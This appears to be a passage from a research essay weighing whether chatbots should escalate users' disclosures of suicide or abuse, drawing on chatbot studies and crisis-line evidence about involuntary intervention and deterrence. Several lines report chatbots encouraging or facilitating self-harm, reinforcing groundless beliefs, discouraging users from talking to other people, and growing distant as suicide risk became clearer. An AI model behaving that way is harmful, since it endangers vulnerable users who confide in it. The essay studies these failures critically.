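- carry on the conversation, and give resources only if the person asks or is clearly in immediate danger
- connect the person to a human immediately

The group's highest-ranked option was acknowledging the person and then showing resources. Opinions were divided on immediate connection to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

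To compare people at different levels of risk, the researchers took the average rank of the three replies that keep the conversation going and subtracted the average rank of the three that lead with resources or a human. A lower rank number is better, so a positive score, on a scale from −3 to +3, means that someone prefers resources or a handoff. The score fell as risk rose, from +1.30 among participants with no suicidal thoughts in the past year to +0.54 among those with any and +0.07 among those with two or more markers of risk, the group most likely to need a human.

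A score of +0.07 is close to indifference, so the group at highest risk did not reject resources and handoffs on the whole. The score combines a helpline number with a live human, so it cannot show whether enthusiasm fell for referral, escalation or both. Two of the three conversational replies also offer resources or options, but only after asking the person something, so participants at higher risk may want a chatbot to ask before it acts. The live-human option did not specify whether the user could decline, and a transfer the user cannot refuse would be much more frightening than a warm handoff.

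It is unclear why the preference falls with risk. People who have been in danger may know from experience what a helpline or a hospital is like. They may not want anyone to stop them, as Freedenthal suggested. Or they may have pictured themselves in the scene while the others pictured a stranger, for whom it is easier to recommend an immediate handoff.

All participants, whatever their risk, rated seven qualities they wanted in a chatbot. Honesty about its uncertainty and limits ranked first, followed by openness about the limits of privacy. Emotional warmth ranked last, though it still scored 3.99 out of 5. Most of these users would apparently want to know beforehand if a company intends to act on what they say.

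### Which suggestions go with contacting someone

Most chatbots already refer people to professional help. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 89.1% had received such a suggestion, but people who received it more often were no more likely to report contacting a professional or a trusted person afterwards. The odds ratio for contacting a professional was 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86), where 1 would mean no link.

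Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were associated with contacting a trusted person (odds ratio 2.00, 1.34 to 3.49). Oddly, they were also more strongly associated with contacting a professional than professional referrals were.

The survey recorded what people remembered over a year, so we cannot tell from it whether the chatbot's suggestion or the user's contact with someone came first. That makes it weak evidence that chatbots should talk less about hotlines and more about friends. A chatbot is more likely to suggest calling a sister if the user has mentioned one, and people with a sister they can mention are more likely to call one. Similarly, the strongest predictor of contacting a professional was already being in therapy (odds ratio 2.33), which suggests that the people who got in touch were often those who already had someone to contact.

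Most respondents in the study by Ajmani and colleagues did something constructive after their conversation: 22% tried a way of coping that the AI had suggested, 20% sought professional care, and 18% talked to a friend or relative. One described the chatbot as a bridge through the night until they could call their regular therapist in the morning. Another 16% went to sleep.

None of the 53 reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One person grew more frustrated with each recommendation and went to bed. Over half of the group had never tried a helpline, so they may have disliked helplines before they used the chatbot. The group is also small. If one in 20 such users did call, a group of 53 would still include no callers about one time in 15. Only four of the 53 described active suicidal thoughts.

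A more serious problem with these accounts is that they may underrepresent the worst experiences. Ajmani and colleagues recruited through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a charity, and asked people to describe their most memorable experience of turning to AI in a crisis. Nearly 80% were satisfied with that experience. But the study could not include anyone who had died, and people whose conversations went badly may have been less willing to spend 45 minutes writing about them.

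### How telling deepens

In 1973, the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor set out social penetration theory, which holds that people reveal more personal things as a relationship develops. Something similar seems to happen with machines. In *Tailored to you* (2026), an experiment that followed people over time, those whose chatbot had a memory shared more opinions and personal experiences than a control group.

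Memory may both encourage and discourage disclosure, though. Cox reports that people who talked to a chatbot with no memory between sessions said they did not feel judged, and one compared it to journaling. Other work found that perfect recall raised worries about privacy. Cox also cites an experiment in which people were more willing to disclose to an "algorithm" than to either a person or an AI assistant. As a system becomes more like someone who knows them, some people may tell it more, while others may worry more about what it thinks of them.

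A chatbot's reply can also depend on what the user said earlier, even when the latest message is the same. In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) had one language model play users who moved between four depths of disclosure, from public facts about themselves to emotional vulnerability. They led four models through different conversation histories and then gave them identical messages. The replies differed measurably in 119 of 832 comparisons (14.3%), most clearly in whether the model went along with the user's own account or challenged it.

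Some of these differences persisted after the conversation moved on from the painful subject. In one run, a simulated user described panic attacks and then spent several turns on schedules and coursework. When the user mentioned having to find a document, the model advised stopping and finding a trusted adult if the search set off another panic attack. Of 38 differences that appeared after a deep disclosure, 30 were still detectable four everyday messages later, though at about 58% of their original size.

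Kwok and colleagues also compared eight models with human supporters in an existing collection of emotional support chats. All eight showed more empathy, validation and agreement than the humans. For several behaviours, the models and humans differed most consistently in how they adapted when the user moved away from a painful subject. Human supporters tended to follow the change of topic, while models often stayed with the earlier distress.

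A real person might find this caring, or might regret having said anything. No real users took part in the experiment, so we can't tell which. Real users might also get the opposite treatment. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), therapists and AI researchers tested one open model, OLMo-2-32b, with conversations that gradually revealed more risk factors for suicide. The model's replies seemed to grow more distant as the danger became clearer. Distant replies may well lead someone to stop talking, even without an alert or a police visit.

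Logs of real conversations are harder to get. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) found 69 messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots acknowledged the painful feelings in 66.2% of these cases, and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%. In 9.9% they encouraged or facilitated self-harm. Because the logs document delusional spirals, the conversations had often already gone wrong, and these percentages should not be taken as typical of ordinary use.

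### What people tell chatbots about abuse

There is far less evidence about abuse, although Levy and colleagues found that it was the experience people most often withheld from clinicians. OpenAI gave prevalence figures for psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but none for abuse. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), which sorted conversations donated by users of companion chatbots, lists trauma and suicidal thoughts among the subjects on which people disclosed most, but does not report abuse separately.

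The remaining evidence is mostly individual accounts. In one of the Reddit posts that Varadarajan and colleagues paraphrase, a woman had asked an AI whether she was just a bad daughter, and it replied that what she described was abuse. Another person wrote that a long chat had helped them realise that someone had groomed them during lockdown. These posts illustrate a theme but don't show how common it is.

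They do show a way of disclosing that surveys and clinics rarely record. Nurses who screen for violence ask the questions, but these people were themselves asking whether the word "abuse" applied. A company that treated such a question as a report would be acting on a conclusion the user had not reached, based on one side of the story. But such a question may be the clearest disclosure a child ever makes.

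### New disclosures or diverted ones?

None of this shows whether people tell chatbots things they would otherwise have kept to themselves or things they would otherwise have told someone. An experiment could test part of this by randomly assigning people to talk to a language model or a human and comparing what they reveal. Such experiments are scarce, and those that come closest did not use a modern chatbot or ask about suicide or abuse. *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics to a Human, a Robot* (2025) draws on three laboratory experiments with 114 participants in total. A human, a small humanoid robot and a Google Nest Mini smart speaker each asked every participant about everyday matters such as money, relationships, work and health. According to *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025), the spread of topics people chose did not differ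 significantly among the three listeners.

That result is weak evidence against the idea that people tell machines different things than they tell other people. The samples were small, the machines were simple, and a student describing exam stress in a soundproof laboratory has little reason to hide anything.

Interviews offer more direct evidence of new disclosures. In *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed people with mental health disorders who used language models. One had withheld information from a therapist but felt freer to share with ChatGPT. Another had struggled to raise sexual anxiety with a therapist or family doctor and found it easier with AI. So some disclosures are new, at least to clinicians. But interviews cannot show how common they are, or whether the same person would eventually have told the therapist without ChatGPT.

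The answer largely determines *v*, the value of telling the machine. Let *s* be the share of chatbot disclosures that a human would otherwise have received. Let *g* be the good that comes of telling a chatbot instead of nobody, and *c* the good lost when someone tells a chatbot instead of a person. Then

*v* = (1 − *s*) × *g* − *s* × *c*,

and *v* is positive only if *s* is less than *g* / (*g* + *c*). Suppose that losing a human listener does twice as much harm as gaining a chatbot does good. Then *v* turns negative as soon as more than a third of chatbot disclosures come at a human's expense. Reiley's belief about her daughter amounts to saying that *s* is high or *c* is large, and Freedenthal's that for many people *s* is close to zero.

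The survey by Varadarajan and colleagues has evidence for both. Many participants had no one they trusted, which makes *s* lower. But most participants in care, and most of those without it, agreed that AI replaced some support they would otherwise have sought from a person. That makes *s* higher, although "some support" could mean a chat about a bad day at work rather than about suicidal thoughts. For 16.3% of participants, AI was the only support they used, and 70% of these people had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, compared with 51.5% of the whole group. Chatbots may have replaced their other support, or they may have had no one else to begin with. The researchers say that their data cannot distinguish these explanations.

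For 54.0% of the participants, a chatbot had encouraged something harmful, reinforced a groundless belief, or discouraged them from talking to other people. Among those with active suicidal thoughts, the share was 66.7%. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read Rottenberg's log for NPR, saw a missed opportunity because ChatGPT never explored why Rottenberg did not want to tell her therapist and did not help her find the words.

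Some participants were already using AI to work out what to say. One organised their thoughts with it before each therapy session, but also found it difficult to stop and was distressed about needing it. When a conversation with a chatbot leads to one with a human, the chatbot hasn't diverted the person from human help, and *g* should include whatever good the human conversation does.

In a better study, researchers would recruit people before they begin confiding in a chatbot and ask them every few weeks whom they had told. If those who took up chatbots then told their friends and therapists less than similar people who did not, that would support Reiley. Even then, the chatbot might not be the cause, since people often turn to one because they are getting worse, and getting worse can itself make them withdraw. Randomly withholding chatbots from suicidal people would be difficult to defend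 and probably impossible to enforce. But researchers could randomly vary whether a chatbot suggests a friend or a helpline after a disclosure, then ask users whom they had spoken to.

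## What happens when a crisis line steps in?

For decades, crisis line workers have had to decide whether to keep listening or send someone when a stranger calls from an unknown location and talks about suicide. Researchers have interviewed some of these callers weeks later, so crisis lines offer the closest human evidence on whether acting on a disclosure helps the person who made it.

The main American line is the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, which took over from an older ten-digit number in July 2022 and also answers texts and online chats. More than 200 independent local centres take the calls. The non-profit Vibrant Emotional Health administers the network, and the federal agency SAMHSA oversees it. The line received 23% more calls, texts and chats in the 2025 fiscal year than in the year before, according to *National Crisis and Support Hotlines* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor,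 GAO.

### How a call runs

A counsellor who takes a call from a suicidal person tries to hear what has happened and work out how much danger the caller is in. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2016) describes four things the counsellor looks for. Desire includes wanting to die, hopelessness and psychological pain. Intent includes a plan, preparations or an attempt already under way. Capability includes whatever makes a person more able to act, such as past attempts or being drunk. Buffers hold a person back, such as reasons for living or a friend who can come over. In the Lifeline's model, desire alone is too common to signal immediate danger, but desire with both intent and capability does signal it. If only one of those two accompanies desire, the assessment may depend on the buffers.

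The counsellor then judges whether the caller is at *imminent risk*, meaning that the caller would probably seriously harm or kill themselves soon if nobody acted. The definition does not specify how many hours count as soon. Christopher Drapeau, Vibrant's director of research, reviewed the network's records in the white paper *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (2024). Drapeau acknowledges that the definition relies on the counsellor's judgement and that two counsellors may judge the same situation differently.

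Few calls reach that point, and most suicidal callers end the call with some kind of plan. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, interviewed 437 suicidal callers. About 73% remembered working out with the counsellor how to stay safe after the call, 67% a plan for what to do if they became suicidal again, and 49% a referral to mental health services.

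When a caller is at imminent risk, the counsellor must try the least intrusive step that will keep the person safe. The caller might agree to let a friend come over, accept a follow-up call, go to a hospital or see a mobile crisis team, which is made up of mental health workers who travel to people. The Lifeline's policy requires counsellors to contact emergency services only as a last resort, if the caller cannot or will not do anything to stay safe, or if an attempt is already in progress. Counsellors cannot see exactly where a caller is, but they can ask a 911 dispatcher to locate the phone.

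For the 2016 study, 132 counsellors at eight centres filled in a form after each call from someone they judged to be at imminent risk, 491 calls in all over nine months in 2012. On 76.4% of the calls, the caller agreed to at least one step towards safety. On 39.1%, the counsellor thought the danger had eased enough by the end that nobody needed to send help. Counsellors sent emergency services with the caller's agreement on 19.1% of the calls and without it on 24.6%.

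An attempt in progress made involuntary intervention much more likely. On 99 calls the caller had already begun an attempt, and counsellors sent emergency services without the caller's agreement on nearly half of these. Counsellors also acted without consent more often when callers engaged little with them (54% of calls) than when callers engaged (18%), and volunteers did so more often (43%) than paid staff (24%). Volunteers answered phones for under seven hours a week on average, compared with more than 28 for paid staff, and Gould and colleagues suspect that this difference explains the gap.

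So a caller's chance of a police visit depends partly on who picks up the phone, and may also depend on how much the caller says. Counsellors knew least about the group of calls that looked most dangerous. For most signs of suicidal desire, they ticked "don't know" on more than three quarters of the forms for those calls. A caller who says little for fear of the police could therefore make a visit more likely, although some callers in this group were probably quiet because they were already attempting suicide.

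### What changes during a call and after it

The first large American study of outcomes ran at eight centres in 2003 and 2004. Kalafat, Gould and Munfakh (2005), in *Hotline Evaluation and Linkage Project Category II*, report that counsellors asked 1,085 suicidal callers the same questions near the beginning and the end of the call. Over half of these callers had a plan, and 8% had done something to harm or kill themselves just before they called. Their intent to die, hopelessness and psychological pain fell during the call. Distress also fell among another 1,617 callers who were in crisis for other reasons.

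Interviewers phoned people back two or three weeks later and reached 380 of the suicidal callers. Since the call, 43.2% had thought about suicide, 7.4% had made a plan and 2.9%, or 11 people, had made an attempt. The published version, *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes* (Gould, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007), also reports that hopelessness and pain had continued to fall. The best predictor of whether someone would be suicidal in those weeks was how strongly they intended to die at the end of the call. Asking about this before hanging up therefore helps a counsellor judge who needs a follow-up call.

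These figures leave out many of the people in most danger. Counsellors assessed only about half of the eligible callers, and they skipped about one eligible caller in eight because the risk was too high. The callers whom interviewers later reached were also at lower risk than those they did not reach. If the other 705 suicidal callers attempted suicide at twice the measured rate, the rate for the whole group would be nearly 5% instead of 2.9%.

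The 2025 study asked callers more bluntly to what extent the call had stopped them from killing themselves. The answer was "a lot" for 69.6% and "a little" for 18.5%, or 88.1% in total. Nearly 98% said the call had helped, and no one said it had made things a lot worse. However, 40.8% had thought about killing themselves again by the time of the interview, on average 13 days after the call. That is close to the 43.2% reported nearly twenty years earlier.

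The 88.1% cannot be a count of lives saved. In the same interview, 111 of the 437 callers said they had been "not at all likely" to act on their thoughts when they called. Even if everyone who did not credit the call with stopping them was among those 111, that leaves at least 57 who said it had stopped them. Some of them were probably expressing gratitude. The question was also leading. When interviewers in the 2003 study asked suicidal callers an open question about how the call had helped, only 14% said it had prevented them from harming or killing themselves.

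Other services have asked their users similar questions, and Gould and colleagues collect the results.

| Service | Who answered | Found it helpful | Effect on suicidal thoughts or acts, by their own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifeline calls, 2020–21 | 437 suicidal callers | Nearly 98% | 88.1% said that the call stopped them from killing themselves |
| Lifeline follow-up calls | Suicidal callers whom counsellors phoned back | 90.6% said that it kept them safe | 80% said that it stopped them from killing themselves |
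| Veterans Crisis Line | 155 users referred on to a suicide prevention team | Nearly 82% | Nearly 83% of suicidal callers said that it helped stop them |
| Lifeline online chat | Suicidal users who completed surveys before and after | About 67% | Nearly half felt less suicidal by the end |
| Crisis Text Line | Texters who completed a survey | Nearly 90% | Nearly half of suicidal texters felt less suicidal by the end |

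The table cannot show that a voice helps more than text, because the callers were surveyed differently. Interviewers questioned them by telephone, while chat and text users filled in automated surveys, and people tend to give kinder answers to an interviewer. The callers in the 2025 study also had two weeks to reflect, while the chat users answered immediately. The chat and text results are probably the better guide to how a typed conversation affects someone, and in them about half of the suicidal users did not report feeling less suicidal.

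Independent listeners have found even smaller effects. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* summarises a study by Brian Mishara and colleagues in which suicidal urgency fell in 16% of users during the conversation, stayed the same in 76% and rose in 8%.

Suicidal thoughts often return, so follow-up calls suit many people who have them. In Gould, Lake and colleagues' *Follow-up with callers to the national suicide prevention lifeline*, 41 counsellors at six centres called back 550 callers after the crisis. Those with past attempts or high risk scores were more likely than others to say the follow-up had kept them safe. A follow-up call is a mild form of escalation because it happens only if the caller agrees.

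Referrals have a more modest record. In *National suicide prevention lifeline*, Gould, Munfakh and colleagues interviewed 376 suicidal and 278 other callers and found that about half of those who received a mental health referral later used mental health care. The 2003 study, which asked only about new referrals, found that about 28% of the suicidal callers who received one had completed an appointment within a few weeks. In the 2025 study, callers who received a referral were no more likely than others to say that the call had stopped them from killing themselves or to be free of suicidal thoughts afterwards. The counsellor's behaviour was much more strongly related to both outcomes. Callers who felt that the counsellor had listened, worked with them on the problem and understood their risk did better on every measure. People who feel better may also remember the counsellor more warmly,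 but the link is consistent with good listening being part of what helps.

### What the studies lack

Hardly any of these studies compare callers with similar people who did not get help. No ethics committee would let researchers refuse to answer a random half of suicidal callers. Kalafat and colleagues name the missing control group as their most important limitation. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, found 17 studies that measured outcomes after the call ended. Only one was a randomised trial, and most measured a single group before and after.

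A before-and-after study cannot show how much of a caller's later improvement came from the crisis line, because people phone at their worst moments and most of those moments pass. If callers rated their distress at 9 out of 10 when they dialled and 5 a fortnight later, the line could have caused all, some or none of that improvement, since callers who got an engaged tone might also have been at 5. The drop within a single call is more convincing because distress does not usually ease by itself in half an hour, but counsellors made those measurements themselves and callers may have wanted to reassure them.

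Researchers can randomise counsellors more easily than callers. In 2008 and 2009, Gould and colleagues tested Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training, a two-day workshop, by randomising the order in which 17 Lifeline centres received it. Monitors listened to about 1,500 calls. By the end of their calls, people who spoke to trained counsellors seemed less depressed, suicidal and overwhelmed, and more hopeful, than those who spoke to counsellors without the training. This is the best evidence that the conversation itself changes something, because chance determined which group of counsellors a caller reached. It does not show how much better off a caller is than someone who never calls, or whether the effect lasts until the next day.

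A research letter in *JAMA* in April 2026 used the national trend in suicides from 1999 to mid-2022 to project how many Americans aged 15 to 34 would have died by suicide had 988 never launched. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *988 lifeline tied to 11% drop in youth suicide deaths*, the projection was 39,901 deaths between the launch and the end of 2024, and the actual number was 35,529, or 11% fewer. Deaths were 18.2% below the projection in the ten states where answered calls had risen most and 10.6% below it in states with low uptake, according to AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026).

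Youth suicides also fell in the low-uptake states, which is a reason for caution. If calls to 988 were the main cause, deaths there should have fallen much less than elsewhere. Something else may have been reducing youth suicides everywhere, and comparing deaths with a projection from the past trend would attribute all of that decline to 988. The gap of about eight percentage points between the two groups of states is a fairer guess at the effect of the extra calls, though states that promoted 988 vigorously may also have improved other services. Among all ages, US suicide deaths fell from 2022 to 2024 and then rose by nearly 250 in 2025 while contacts with 988 kept growing, according to KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026). One slightly worse year does not refute the *JAMA* letter, but it suggests that call volume is only one of several influences on the national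 figure.

Even if 988 saves lives, we cannot tell how from the letter. Nearly all the callers behind those figures had a conversation and perhaps got a referral, while a small minority received a visit they had not agreed to.

### When the caller has not agreed

For years the Lifeline told the public that fewer than 2% of its calls involved emergency services. Drapeau's white paper broke that figure down for the first time, using reports from local centres between fiscal years 2020 and 2023.

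| What the centres recorded | Calls | Share of all calls |
|---|---|---|
| Answered calls | 1,968,317 | 100% |
| Caller at imminent risk | 66,209 | 3.4% |
| Emergency services sent with the caller's agreement | 16,779 | 0.9% |
| Emergency services sent without agreement | 16,402 | 0.8% |
| Emergency services sent, but the person could not be found | 5,578 | 0.3% |

The centres did not record whether people in the last row had agreed, so the share of calls that led to involuntary intervention is between 0.8% and 1.1%. The "around 1%" in news reports comes from this range.

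That figure is an average over everyone who calls, including lonely people, people asking about a relative and people who need a clinic's number, so it understates the risk of involuntary intervention for someone who is suicidal. Gould and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of Lifeline callers were suicidal. If that still holds and all the involuntary interventions involved suicidal people, the rate among them is between 3% and 5%, or around one in 25. There was one involuntary intervention for every four callers whom counsellors recorded as being at imminent risk.

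Drapeau acknowledges several flaws in these data. Centres chose whether to report, and the number of local centres doing so fell from 92 to 20. Most of the calls came before the switch to 988. Some centres reported contradictory figures for the same month, and some may not have counted callers as being at imminent risk if the danger had eased by the end of the call. Centres also differ in how often they send emergency services. Among four that supplied records for 2007, one did so on 0.5% of its calls and another on 8.5%. Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, reports newer data suggesting that intervention rates quadrupled in 988's first year. Vibrant's figures do not show this, but too few centres were reporting by then to rule it out.

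Crisis lines are more likely to intervene without a person's consent when a relative or friend calls about them. In reports from 163 centres in 2021, counsellors sent emergency services on 48% of the third-party calls in which they recorded imminent risk, and they did so without the person's agreement nearly twice as often as with it. The counsellor cannot calm the person or ask what they want, because the person is not on the line. An AI company that phoned a crisis line about one of its users would be in the same position as the relative or friend.

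Little is known about what happens to people after responders arrive. The white paper records dispatches but, as CBS News' *Will 988 call the police?* points out, not how many of the responders were police and how many were paramedics. It also does not track people who were taken to hospital. CLASP (2024), an anti-poverty advocacy group, complained that neither SAMHSA nor Vibrant had released any data on involuntary commitment after a call. In April 2024, SAMHSA drew up a plan for states to report how many contacts led to a police response, but this would not show whether callers were better or worse off a month later.

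The outcome studies do not fill this gap, and nobody has measured the effects of involuntary visits, the most drastic thing a crisis line does. Counsellors did not invite anyone who had needed emergency services to take part in the 2025 interviews, so the 88.1% includes no one who got an involuntary visit. The 2016 study did cover those calls, but the researchers followed no one up because they judged that they could not ethically or feasibly ask people at imminent risk for consent. They say they cannot tell whether counsellors assessed the danger correctly or chose the right response.

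Researchers could learn a good deal without withholding help from anyone. Within a centre, chance mostly determines whether a call goes to a volunteer or an experienced member of staff, and volunteers acted without consent nearly twice as often. If researchers matched phone numbers to later hospital and death records, they could compare callers who happened to reach a cautious counsellor with callers who happened to reach a more patient one. The results would be close to those of a randomised trial if the counsellors were otherwise equally good at talking to people, which is doubtful. The line would also have to keep callers' identities and trace them, which would alarm some callers.

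### A last resort, or a betrayal

The operator gives its reasons in a 988 Lifeline statement on police involvement (2024). People close to suicide usually remain ambivalent until the end, and someone who has called a suicide prevention service has shown some wish to live. Extreme distress narrows a person's thinking until they cannot see alternatives, and psychosis, drugs or alcohol may impair their judgement further. On this view, a refusal of help during a crisis is a poor guide to what the person would want the next day.

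These are serious reasons to distrust a refusal, but they do not show that sending the police works. The Lifeline itself refers to the "questionable efficacy of a law enforcement response", and the same document lists the harms. Armed officers have injured and killed people in mental distress, and Black people, Indigenous people, LGBTQ people and disabled people face particular danger. A visit can cause trauma and shame, reveal a young person's sexuality to their family or enrage a violent partner. A hospital bill can worsen the money troubles that helped bring on the crisis. The experience may also deter someone from asking for help again.

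Since 2024 the Lifeline has required its centres to look for local alternatives to 911 and to train counsellors about these harms. Drapeau told CBS News he doubted that a line could give up involuntary intervention entirely, because someone who makes an attempt during the call may need a doctor. The operator's case for intervening is strongest in that situation, because the person may soon be unable to consent, and an ambulance crew can treat an injury whether or not it was right to send them. The case is weaker when someone has only talked about what they intend to do, because the benefit then depends on a counsellor's prediction.

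The argument from ambivalence also applies better to a crisis line than to a chatbot. Someone who dials 988 has chosen a service whose stated purpose is to prevent suicide. Sophie Rottenberg had not made that choice when she confided in ChatGPT, using a prompt that asked it to keep everything private.

Leigh, Latty and colleagues reject visits without consent outright in *The Problem with 988*, their 2024 report for Trans Lifeline, a peer-support phone line run by and for transgender people. They gathered 210 survey responses and 26 interviews from people who had been through mental health crises. They argue that these visits lead to forced hospitalisation, violence and lasting psychological harm, especially for people who already have reason to fear the police. They want crisis lines to stop these interventions, stop working with the police and stop assessing suicide risk altogether.

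Part of their complaint is that the Lifeline advertises itself as private and confidential without telling people in the same advertisements that a counsellor may send responders to their door. The researchers also filed public-records requests with SAMHSA in 2022 and 2023 and sent questions to several national hotlines, most of which did not answer. Vibrant's white paper, published in the same year as their report, addresses some of the complaint, but not the part about what happens to people after a crisis line steps in.

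Mad in America describes people who called 988 to talk and then found police or an ambulance crew at the door. Some say that hospital staff stripped them by force, put them in solitary confinement or treated them against their will. These accounts show that such things happen to people who call a helpline, but not how often, because the journalists and researchers were looking for people with experiences like these. People saved by an unwanted ambulance have less reason to come forward, and those who died after a counsellor decided against sending help cannot. Trans Lifeline also has an interest in the dispute, since hotlines can receive 988 funding only if they accept the network's rules, including the one on emergency intervention.

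Samaritans, the charity that runs the best-known helpline in Britain and Ireland, has traditionally left more of the decision to the caller. It was founded on the idea that volunteers listen without judging and that adults keep the right to decide what happens next, even when they are talking about suicide. In an online survey that Gould and colleagues cite, callers reported feeling less alone, afraid and anxious after contacting Samaritans, and more hopeful and inclined to live. American callers say much the same about a line that will override their wishes, so satisfaction surveys do not help much in choosing between the two policies.

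The American network used to intervene less. In 2003 and 2004, researchers listened silently to calls at centres in a forerunner of the Lifeline and heard 33 in which an attempt was in progress. They knew of emergency services going to six of those callers. Eight others changed their minds while talking, and in the remaining 19 cases the researchers observed nothing that reduced the danger. Worried by such findings, the Lifeline wrote its policy on imminent risk, and by 2012 counsellors were sending emergency services to 77% of callers with an attempt in progress. Nobody has shown whether more of the later callers survived, though it would be surprising if leaving people in such danger were the better policy.

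### Does fear of the police keep people from calling?

Drapeau cites an April 2023 survey of 5,052 American adults that Ipsos ran for the Pew Charitable Trusts, a research foundation. He reports that 41% were concerned that using 988 would bring the police, 40% that someone would force them to go to hospital and 23% that they would end up in jail. CBS News, reporting on the same survey, says around one in five worried about the police or forced hospitalisation. Neither explains the difference, which may come from counting different groups of respondents, so the 41% should be treated with caution.

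Whichever figure is right, the share of people who worry about the police is far larger than the 1% of callers who get an involuntary visit. The worry can still be rational, because people deciding whether to call are often suicidal, and suicidal callers face a higher rate of 3% to 5%. They may also expect a counsellor to judge them to be at imminent risk. Even a small chance of a very bad outcome is enough to put people off.

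But the survey asked people about their concerns, and most were not in crisis when they answered, so it did not establish how many would not call because of those concerns. People who dread the hospital may call anyway when the alternative is worse, and others may tell an interviewer that they would certainly call and then find that they cannot.

Records of actual use are also hard to interpret. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) reports that calls, texts and chats in March 2026 were 15% higher than a year earlier and nearly 50% higher than two years earlier. Fear of the police has evidently not stopped the line from growing, but the number of contacts could still have been higher without it. A shorter number, better advertising and greater need would all increase contacts, which could hide the effect of fear. *Is the 988 Lifeline Actually Working?* (Wise, 2026) reports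 that fewer than one in five people in crisis use 988. Some of the others will have stayed away out of fear, but many will have had a therapist or a friend to turn to, or never thought of calling.

Callers can also be deterred from mentioning suicide during a call. When interviewers phoned back 801 people who had called the centres in 2003 and 2004 about other crises, 52 of those who had since thought about suicide said they had already been suicidal when they first called. Of these, 27 had told the counsellor, 17 (about a third) had not, and 8 could not remember. Some may have feared what the counsellor would do. Others may have had no opening, and Kalafat and colleagues concluded that counsellors should ask every caller about suicide. In 2012, counsellors knew that the caller had made an earlier imminent-risk call to the same centre on 15% of the calls they recorded, so being classed as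 at imminent risk does not stop everyone from calling again. The forms did not show whether any of those earlier calls had ended with the police. Experiments on therapy and research, which vary the promise of confidentiality, come closer to measuring deterrence.

Since involuntary interventions are rare, each one has to do a great deal of good to justify even a little deterrence. Let *q* be the share of callers who get an involuntary visit, *B* the average extra good that a visit does, *v* the good an ordinary call does compared with not calling, and *d* the share of would-be callers who stay away because of the visits. By the same reasoning as before, the practice does more good than harm only if

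*q* × *B* > *v* × *d* / (1 − *d*).

With *q* at 1%, a practice that deters one would-be caller in a hundred breaks even when each visit does about as much good as one ordinary call. If it deters one in ten, each visit has to do as much good as 11 calls. Visits may easily do that much good if they often save lives, because preventing one death may be worth a very large number of comforting conversations. But some of those conversations may save lives too. And if most visits go to people who would have survived anyway and who come home frightened and in debt, *B* could be small or even negative.

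## Do people hide suicidal thoughts when telling has consequences?

To measure whether consequences deter people from disclosing suicidal thoughts, researchers have to ask similar people the same question and vary only what will happen to the answer. Very few studies have done this, partly because a researcher who learns that someone is in danger can hardly promise to do nothing. Each of those studies has a flaw. In many more surveys and interviews, people explain why they kept quiet.

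### The same question under different promises

Lothen-Kline, Howard and colleagues (2003), in *Truth and consequences*, compared what adolescents reported before and after a change to the consent form in a long-term prevention study. The researchers first promised confidentiality, but later warned that they might have to tell parents or other professionals about anyone who reported being suicidal. According to Ruiz-Canela, Lopez-del Burgo and colleagues (2013), in *Observational research with adolescents*, 8% of the adolescents, aged 12 to 17, reported suicidal thoughts under the promise and 1% under the warning.

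*Exploring Adolescent Experiences with Disclosing Self-Injurious Thoughts and Behaviors Across Settings* (Fox, Bettis and colleagues, 2021) describes this as adolescents being 7% less likely to disclose, which badly understates the drop. The rate fell by seven percentage points from a starting rate of 8%, a reduction of about seven-eighths.

The forms were not randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and the 1% rate may be based on very few people. Some of the drop may also come from teenagers who would have ticked yes carelessly or as a joke if a parent weren't going to hear of it. But such answers would have to make up most of the original 8% to explain the whole drop, which is hard to believe.

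Soldiers have a reason to hide suicidal thoughts, since a record of them may harm their careers. For *The Impact of Varying Levels of Confidentiality on Disclosure of Suicidal Thoughts* (2015), Anestis and Green gave 789 members of the US National Guard, a reserve force, two measures of current suicidal thoughts. The soldiers knew that their answers to one could get them referred to on-site military mental health staff, who would not see their answers to the other. On the private measure, 9.4% reported suicidal thoughts, compared with 6.0% on the one that could lead to a referral.

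The soldiers' answers were less consistent than those two figures suggest. Of those who reported suicidal thoughts privately, 61.5% denied them on the measure with consequences, but 39.0% of those who reported them on that measure denied them on the private one. About 46 soldiers reported suicidal thoughts only in private, about 18 only where staff might see it, and fewer than 30 both times.

Fear of consequences cannot explain the 18. Some of them may have wanted the referral, and others may have given different answers because the two questions were worded differently. If the same inconsistency accounts for some of the 46, the net drop from 9.4% to 6.0%, or about a third, is a better estimate of deterrence than 61.5%. Even that estimate is uncertain because the researchers did not vary the order of the measures, so soldiers may have grown tired or more candid as they went along.

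Ford and colleagues ran a randomised study, but they asked about an imaginary doctor. In *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997), 562 pupils at three Californian high schools listened to a recording of a medical appointment in which the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions, or did not mention it. The pupils then said in an anonymous questionnaire how they would behave with that doctor. Among pupils who heard either promise, 46.5% were willing to disclose sensitive information about sex, drugs or mental health, compared with 39% of those whose doctor did not mention confidentiality. The share who said they would go back to the doctor was 72% after the complete promise and 62% after the one with exceptions.

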